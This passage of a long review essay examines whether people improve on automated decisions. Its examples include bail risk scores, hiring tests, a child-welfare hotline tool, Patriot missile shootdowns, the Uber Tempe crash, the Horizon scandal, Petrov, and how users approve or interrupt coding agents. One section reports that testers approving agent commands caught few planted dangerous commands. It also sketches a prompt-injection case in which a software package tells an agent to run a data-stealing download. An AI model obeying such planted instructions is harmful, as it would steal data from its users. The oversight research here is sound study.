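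People can also misjudge their own dependence, as some of the data analysts in Anthropic's trial did. Self-reports can still be informative. Shen and Tamkin's participants without AI said they had learned more, and on average they were right, but they were describing only the previous half-hour. A worker asked about a gradual change over several years has to compare their current ability with what they remember of their past ability.

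### When a lost skill matters

Dennett's warning to "use it or lose it" doesn't specify which skills are worth keeping, and hardly anyone misses some of them, such as fast long division. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as examining hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if people lose the abilities they need when the machine is unavailable, works poorly or gives misleading results.

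Losing a skill to automation matters if people need that skill to notice the machine's errors. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test such skills, namely reading code, finding errors in it and understanding the concepts behind it. They left out questions that required writing code, partly because they expect the details of syntax to matter less as AI improves.

How much skill a person needs to catch an AI's error depends partly on the kind of error. If the AI marks a harmless fold as a polyp, the doctor only has to recognise that it is harmless. If the AI misses a polyp, the doctor has to find it by searching the whole bowel, which is the skill the AI was supposed to supplement. A doctor who has stopped searching can still reject false alarms, but will miss the polyps that the AI misses.

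Some loss of skill may still be worth accepting. Suppose a doctor working alone misses 30% of polyps, an AI misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 6%. If the doctor gets out of practice and misses 45% alone, together they miss 9%, still far less than the original 30%. The loss is serious when the AI is off, because the doctor then misses 45% instead of 30%. With these invented numbers, patients as a whole are better off than before the AI arrived if it is on in more than about 42% of examinations.

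Bainbridge's impossible task limits what practice can achieve. If even a well-practiced expert could not tell that the machine was wrong, practice would not help anyone catch its errors, though it would still help them take over when the machine stopped working.

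## Records of real decisions where people could overrule the machine

Courts, employers and public agencies often record both what the machine recommended and what the person decided. These records are more direct evidence of whether people improve real decisions when they overrule a machine, which planted errors and tests of unaided skill don't show.

It is hard to tell whether the person or the machine was right. If a risk score recommends keeping a defendant in jail until trial and the judge releases him, the court later learns whether he stayed out of trouble, but if the score recommends release and the judge jails him, nobody can learn what he would have done. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and child-welfare agencies with families they don't visit. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

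Looking only at the known outcomes can be misleading. Suppose a judge releases half of the defendants whom an algorithm would have jailed, and few of those released commit crimes. We can't tell from their records alone whether the algorithm overestimated the danger from the whole group, or whether it was right about most of them and the judge picked out the safe ones.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

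*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines the decisions of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. In each of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judge received a report that scored the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. By law, the judges could consider only those two risks, so researchers have a clear standard for judging their decisions.

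A judge may override an algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, even if she agrees with it about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

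This requires knowing how the low-scoring defendants she jailed would have behaved. The researchers could estimate this because the court's shift system assigned judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so their records show how nearly all such defendants behave when released. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the line to the point where every defendant goes free. Without this method, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how one assumed the jailed defendants would have behaved.

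With it, the estimate was 90%. The judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. That estimate is also imprecise, but the differences between judges were not just luck, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

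The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts did little to predict risk. They were also more willing to release people whose reports noted a warning sign that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to others. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The two groups overrode the algorithm at about the same rate and used the facts available to it in much the same way, and the better judges had no more experience on the bench.

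The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no significant change. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers sorted judges using noisy estimates, so these descriptions are only suggestive.

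Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges had a different goal, such as preventing the worst crimes even if more defendants missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearings generally lasted under five minutes. Judges who had time to question the defendant might find more good reasons to overrule the algorithm.

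The data end in March 2020. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and their estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm did not change during review. That algorithm was a simple points system. When they compared the judges with a more sophisticated one, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

### Recommendations as cover

Judges may have poor reasons for following a score as well as for overriding one. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky that made it possible to separate the effect of an algorithm's advice from that of its prediction. Before June 2011, the state's judges could see whether the algorithm rated a defendant's risk of misconduct as low, moderate or high. A new policy then recommended that they not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants,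 but the method for calculating risk stayed the same.

Decisions without money bail rose by 50% among these defendants. The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some judges had previously ignored, so Albright estimated how much of the rise this requirement explained. In cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

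The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it reduced the blame they would face if a released defendant committed a crime, because whoever designed the recommendation would share it. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could see without an algorithm that these people were low-risk.

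Albright avoids the problem of missing outcomes by studying judges' decisions, which the records include for every defendant. But the results can't show whether the judges were right to follow the recommendation. If they had been setting money bail mainly to protect themselves, following it may have improved their decisions.

Albright found that the judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier version of Albright's work, which attributed the widening racial gap in detention to two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

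Equal scores do not guarantee equal risk, so a judge could have had good reasons for some of these overrides. But what a judge knows about a particular defendant cannot explain a difference between counties. Leaving the final decision to people can therefore produce unequal results even if every judge sees the same advice. Human discretion does not always widen racial gaps, however. About a third of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm would have had, and the more accurate judges tended to be in this group.

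Overall, Kentucky's judges did not follow the recommendations closely. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), following every recommendation would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. The rise could be this small despite the large change in bail decisions partly because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

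Two other studies suggest that people can follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined US immigration detention, where the authorities' risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers mostly followed the changed advice, becoming only slightly more likely to override recommendations to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

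### Managers who hired against a test

Hiring managers might have better reasons than judges to override a machine, because they can consider anything they notice in an interview, while courts restrict what a judge may consider. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendation but could hire someone else.

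The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare hiring with and without it. In an earlier draft, they reported that testing increased the time new employees stayed in the job by about 15%.

Because the researchers could not observe how rejected applicants would have done, they compared managers who faced similar pools of applicants but overrode the test at different rates, rather than trying to judge individual overrides. If managers made exceptions because they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with workers who were at least as good. But the managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers on average.

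This comparison assumes that the applicant pools are similar in ways the records may not show. A manager at an unpopular location might lose her best applicants to other employers and have to hire people with lower scores, which would look like overriding the test. Length of service also doesn't capture everything that makes a good employee, and a manager may accept someone who will leave sooner because they treat customers better.

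The result still casts doubt on the idea that managers' exceptions usually reflect valuable inside knowledge. It also shows that algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues found in forecasting experiments, may do harm in a real workplace, although the managers could equally have acted out of favouritism or confidence in their own judgement.

### A faulty score on a child-welfare hotline

Overrides look more useful when something is wrong with the machine. Staff on a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, a tool began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scored a child's risk of being removed from home at 18 or higher, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

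The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong information. For example, some database searches had returned zeros for families that did have a history with public services. Most scores were right or close to it, but some were far off. Because the workers had not known about the fault, their decisions up to December 2017 formed a natural experiment.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been. This gave them a benchmark for every call, including those the county never investigated, so they did not need to know what happened to each child. The correct score is only an estimate of risk, though, so a worker who departed from it was not necessarily wrong.

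The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on their screens. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They dismissed 43% of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, but they also seem to have dismissed about 29% of the calls that deserved the label, a share that hardly varied with the score they saw.

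Among the families in that middle band who were investigated, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers' suspicions were well founded, but the figures don't cover the families they decided not to investigate.

Part of the apparent skill could also come from recalculating the scores. Case records change over time, for instance when the agency identifies a different person as the suspected abuser. If an investigation led to such a change, the recalculated score might be higher because the worker had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

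The workers had several advantages over the bail judges. They heard the call itself, and they could check the tool's source records, which still had the family's correct history. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool arrives would do as well, which is another form of the never-skilling problem.

People don't always correct wrong recommendations this well. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of recommended prison sentences that had been miscalculated. Recommendations that were too high or too low changed the sentences that judges imposed.

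The child-welfare workers and the bail judges also had different tasks. The workers could catch the fault by noticing that a score did not fit a record in front of them, while the judges had to predict people's behaviour better than a score that was working as intended. Someone may be good at spotting errors in a machine's inputs but poor at improving on its conclusions when the inputs are right. If so, an employer could encourage staff to override a score when they find an error in its inputs, and ask for stronger reasons when they only have a different hunch. This rule would sometimes block the best judges, who did improve on a working algorithm.

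### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

A bail judge makes one decision about each recommendation, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to make dozens of decisions an hour. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action, though they could choose to approve everything automatically. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93% for these requests. Like the Spanish police's 95% agreement with VioGén, that figure doesn't show whether people were checking.

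Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything the agent did in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions.

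Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently. Beginners who approve each step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something looks wrong. If experienced users had merely stopped paying attention, we would expect more automatic approval but fewer interruptions.

This could be better supervision. A command may look harmless even when the overall plan is wrong, so someone who checks commands one by one can miss the important mistake. Constant requests also use up attention on trivial actions. In programming, the user can often test the finished code, which may reveal more than reading every command that produced it. If the code doesn't work, they can usually restore an earlier version.

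This approach is dangerous when an action can't be undone, because the user may not notice a mistake until the damage is done. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its general programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents could reliably identify those actions, they would need to ask for approval about once in every 125 actions, which might be rare enough for people to still read each request.

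The usage data fit Anthropic's explanation but don't prove it. The averages don't show that the same people both auto-approved everything and interrupted more. The extra interruptions could have come mostly from experienced users who still approved actions one by one. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They were also unusually heavy users. The approval data covered people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

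People also interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions. About 32% were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, another 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some were because the user already had enough help. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People can therefore intervene less because there is less to correct.

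People were also less involved in complex tasks, where checking might matter most. On Anthropic's general programming interface, they had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. These are upper estimates, because the classification sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was.

We can't judge whether experienced users supervise better without knowing what share of the agent's mistakes they catch. Usage records can't tell us this, because they don't identify harmful actions that nobody noticed or show what would have happened if a user hadn't stopped an action. The bail judges' decisions raised the same problem of unobserved outcomes.

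### Dangerous commands among routine requests

Planting a known error avoids that problem but makes the situation less natural. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* described a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the agent and approved its commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. They also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which software blocks actions it classifies as harmful and lets the agent carry out others without approval.

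The table shows how often the testers and auto mode stopped the command. (The 137 and 110 come from subtraction.)

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as Parasuraman and Manzey's attention theory would predict. Each person saw only one planted command, so an earlier one could not have put them on guard.

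Adding a human check to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all commands. The numbers are small, but the commands that auto mode missed also seem to have been especially hard for people to catch, as Edakoth and colleagues found with false face matches.

Paid testers probably had less to lose than programmers working on their own files, so people may be more careful in ordinary use. The value of auto mode also depends on how often it blocks harmless commands, which a catch rate doesn't measure. The study mainly shows that asking for approval at every step is a weak safeguard. Because participants approved requests one at a time, it doesn't show whether people who watch and interrupt would have done better.

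Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 and concluded that auto mode led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety system had flagged them for review. They may therefore not represent ordinary use. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans that August, which gives it an interest in the result.

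The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests won't make people behave safely, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about auto mode. He points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also worries about attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a software package might tell the agent to download files before running a test, using a program that steals data. Neither a person nor a filter could easily tell that request from a normal one. Willison would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage even when nobody notices the mistake.

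## Investigations of accidents and wrongful official decisions

Most of the studies described so far count hundreds of decisions but reveal little about why any one person went along with a machine. Accident investigators trace the causes of a single failure. They can read the machine's logs, question the people involved and find out what their employers had taught them. Three of the cases below ended in deaths or wrongful convictions. In the fourth, a Soviet officer correctly disbelieved a computer that reported a nuclear attack.

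### Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance in the war. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

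In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower, in a crowded sky where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

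The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the battery's crew to fire at such missiles in self-defence. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed to do so. The Defense Science Board found that this equipment had performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so the crew had little information to check against their own screen.

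The crew could have held their fire, but the Army had trained them to trust the software, and the British inquiry found that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. They also lacked time and information. Inattention was not the main problem in that minute, but it is a risk in such work. A general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

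A precaution taken after that accident contributed to the next one. Commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley explains that the interceptor searched for the missile and found the F-18 instead.

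That officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or, in the rush, forgot what would happen. He thought he was keeping the decision for himself, so this was not a case of accepting a wrong recommendation. An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, but Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they were about to hit a friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so the Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 flights. But crews had to decide whether to fire only when the system had already reported a threat. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise rate, and nobody had this figure in advance. Still, it shows how a system can be wrong very rarely overall but quite often when its operators must act, and why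 a crew told only the overall rate might reasonably trust it.

The other nine engagements were against real Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board counts eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage. A crew that distrusted every warning might have let one through, at a time when commanders feared chemical warheads. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley thinks a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war. The rule did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles at them.

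The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful that this would be enough. The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He has some stake in showing that the accidents were predictable because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, though he gave that warning 11 years before they happened.

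### The test car in Tempe

Unlike the Patriot crews, the operator of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, could have seen the machine's mistake just by looking through the windscreen. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car, a Volvo running Uber's software, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In an investigation published in 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds.

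| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed the classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent, then held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking hard for things that were not there. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

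The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching it, but the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked back at the road about a second before impact. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down before hitting her.

Inattention was the only one of the five obstacles to second-guessing a machine that plainly applied. The operator lacked time only because she looked up so late, and the alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to help. She had the authority and the controls to stop the car at any time.

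The NTSB also examined why Uber had relied so heavily on one person's attention. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also mentioned Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak regulation of testing.

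A second operator might not have saved her. In Skitka's flight simulator, having a partner who also had other work made no significant difference. Watching the road is not always enough either. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object ahead. Those drivers were volunteers and may have assumed that the experimenters would keep them safe.

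### Horizon and the people who objected

The British Post Office scandal went on for more than 15 years, and nobody involved had to make a split-second decision. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, calculated how much money each post office branch should have. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing when it was not. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions based on such figures, Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Others put the number above 900, partly because the Post Office did not bring all the prosecutions itself.

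*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls this automation bias because people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them. That may be true of some investigators, lawyers and judges, but the people who used Horizon every day were often the first to doubt it. Many branch managers knew they had taken nothing and told the Post Office the figures must be wrong. According to the High Court, they could not register a dispute in Horizon when they closed their monthly accounts.

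These branch managers were paying attention and had plenty of time. But they lacked information, because they could not see the records that would have revealed a bug, and they lacked authority, because the Post Office could hold them liable for the shortfall whatever they said. The Post Office's own managers and lawyers could have stopped the prosecutions, and Fujitsu's staff could have told the courts about the faults.

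The law made it harder for the managers to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use evidence from it. GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports that in 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed such evidence accurate. In 1997, the commission recommended abolishing the requirement, and Parliament did so, the Law Gazette reports. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

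A defendant can rebut the presumption, but needs evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that the Post Office did not have to prove Horizon reliable, while branch managers lacked the computing and accounting skills to prove it faulty. *UK Courts Face Historic Shift in Digital Evidence Standards*, an account of a proposed reform, reports that nobody directly cited the presumption in the branch managers' cases, though experts thought it had influenced how courts treated the evidence. The presumption may therefore have influenced what lawyers thought worth arguing more than it decided particular trials.

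The presumption also has a statistical problem. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 branches each balance their accounts every month, and the software wrongly reports a serious shortfall once in 1,000 times. It is right 99.9% of the time, but it produces 120 false shortfalls a year. If 60 managers a year actually steal, two-thirds of the shortfalls that reach investigators are false. As with the Patriots, the system's overall reliability is the wrong figure to use, because a court sees only the branches where money seems to be missing.

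Anyone who suspected this could have asked whether so many branch managers were likely to have turned to theft. Kahn and colleagues describe the Post Office as preferring the unlikely explanation that hundreds of them were thieves. But each defendant stood trial separately, so a judge or jury saw one shortfall and one person's excuse for it. The Post Office was in a much better position to see the pattern across cases.

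Whether this was over-deference depends on what the Post Office's leaders believed. An executive who sincerely trusted Horizon despite the complaints was too deferential, but one who knew it was faulty and let prosecutions continue was using it to deceive the courts. The public inquiry has so far published only Volume 1 of its final report, which covers the scandal's human impact and redress. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the inquiry concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. The inquiry also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of what happened to them.

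The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) explains that the inquiry's wider remit includes what senior executives at both companies knew and when. The rest of the inquiry's report was still unpublished at the end of November 2026. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, relaying the BBC, says it is expected in early 2027. The police are focusing on 15 suspects. Rowe reports that they have questioned 12 of them under caution and are still preparing files for prosecutors, who have not yet decided on any charges.

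Reform of the presumption has also been slow. In January 2025, the government asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, warned at the time against a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence.

The UK government said it wanted to protect people better from miscarriages of justice. In September 2026, its page still labelled the call for evidence as closed, the label the site uses before the government publishes a response.

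Members of the House of Lords have kept pressing for change. In a debate on 10 March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish complained that the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable would stay in place. He asked the minister to address it in the procedural rules for civil as well as criminal courts. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. As far as the published record shows, the presumption was still in place in autumn 2026.

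A new rule would have drawbacks. The old rule could defeat a sound prosecution on a technicality, which is why the Law Commission wanted to abolish it. It might not have protected the branch managers either, if a witness had been willing to vouch for Horizon. The government has cautioned that changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. A duty to disclose known bugs and complaints from other branches would have addressed the managers' lack of information more directly, if the Post Office had obeyed it.

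### What Stanislav Petrov did

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that received satellite warnings. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and the usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

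No full official investigation of the incident is public, so the evidence is weaker than in the other cases. The story became known in the 1990s through Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had been one of Petrov's superiors, and later through interviews with Petrov. Their accounts agree that the satellite system gave a false warning and that Petrov reported it as false. His reasons are known almost entirely from what he recalled years later.

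Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. He also had more specific reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new warning system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He thought the warning was about as likely to be real as false. In most accounts, he had around five minutes to decide. He told the BBC in 2013 that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second he took left the country's leaders with less time.

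Many retellings go further and credit Petrov with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. He did not control any missiles. His job was to report what the system had detected, and senior officers and political leaders would have decided how to respond. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted that nobody would have launched on the basis of a single warning system. The mission had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but it was right that there were other steps between Petrov and a launch. Nobody can know what those above him would have done if he had reported a real attack at such a tense point in the Cold War.

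None of the five obstacles stopped Petrov. He was alert, he had a few minutes, and he was allowed to give his own judgement. As an engineer he understood the system's weaknesses, and he had ground radar as a second source. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and a failed identification system, and they had been trained to trust the screen. These differences explain much of why he doubted his machine and they did not, even if he was no braver or wiser than they were.

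His reasoning could also have been wrong. A small first strike meant to destroy the Soviet command would have looked much like the warning he received, and ground radar could not have detected missiles until they rose above the horizon. We admire his decision partly because it turned out to be right.

In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation concluded that, under stress, they had fitted the data to the attack they expected. Kahn and colleagues use Aegis as an example of bias against automation. The crew relied on their idea of what an attack would look like, as Petrov had when he rejected a false warning, but theirs led them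 to overlook accurate data.

### Blaming the last person

Critics of the idea of "over-trust" object that it leads people to blame individuals for bad design. People who decide that an operator trusted a machine too much may be tempted to retrain or punish the operator and leave the machine unchanged. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, Madeleine Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone", in which a person with limited control over an automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

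All three failures above support her point to some degree. After the F-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the shot. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but charged the operator. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

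The word "over-trust" does not adequately describe the Horizon case. Branch managers refused to believe the computer system and were then blamed for its errors, so it would have been absurd to tell them to be more sceptical of computers.

One way to tell a personal failing from a design fault is to ask whether a typical replacement would have done the same. Another Patriot crew with the same training and screens, and only a minute to decide, might well have fired at the Tornado. The Tempe operator is a harder case, because plenty of people would have kept their phones out of sight, as Uber's rules required. But a company that asks many people to watch a nearly faultless car for hours can be confident that some will stop watching, even if it can't predict which ones.

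US regulators reasoned similarly about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues report that the regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a role, and judged that the design did too little to keep drivers engaged. If misuse is foreseeable, the manufacturer can be at fault for failing to prevent it even when the driver is also at fault.

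Elish's argument does not mean that the operator is always a scapegoat. Kahn and colleagues observe that when autonomous vehicles crash, people often blame the software and give too little attention to the driver's misuse. Feeling responsible may also help people stay alert, though Skitka's finding that people who felt responsible made fewer errors does not prove it. But accountability can only help people who can do something about the error, and threatening the Patriot crew with a reprimand would not have repaired the identification system.

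"Over-deference" can describe what happened without settling who was to blame. The Tempe operator neglected her duty to watch the road, and her employer had created conditions in which an operator was likely to do so. Both failures were causes of Herzberg's death, and fixing either might have prevented it.

### What the investigators could not count

A single investigation can refute a general claim about safety. The standby procedure helped to cause the loss of the F-18, which shows that adding a human decision does not always make a weapon safer. Investigations can also uncover causes that an experimenter would not have thought to include, such as the one-second pause in Uber's software or a letter the Post Office wrote five years before the law changed.

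Investigations of accidents and wrongful official decisions are a poor guide to how often deference goes wrong, because investigators choose their cases by the outcome. If a test driver looks at her phone and the car stops safely by itself, nobody opens an inquiry. Cases in which people wrongly distrusted a machine can be just as hard to find. If a crew ignores a correct warning and the missile lands in the desert, there may be no report. A collection of accidents in which people trusted a machine would look much the same whether trusting it was usually a mistake or prevented far more deaths than it caused.

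The Patriot record is unusual because it includes the nine engagements in which the system was right. The two shootdowns alone would seem to support keeping the automatic mode switched off, but that decision also depends on how many missiles a more cautious crew would have missed and what those missiles would have hit. The war provided no evidence on either question.

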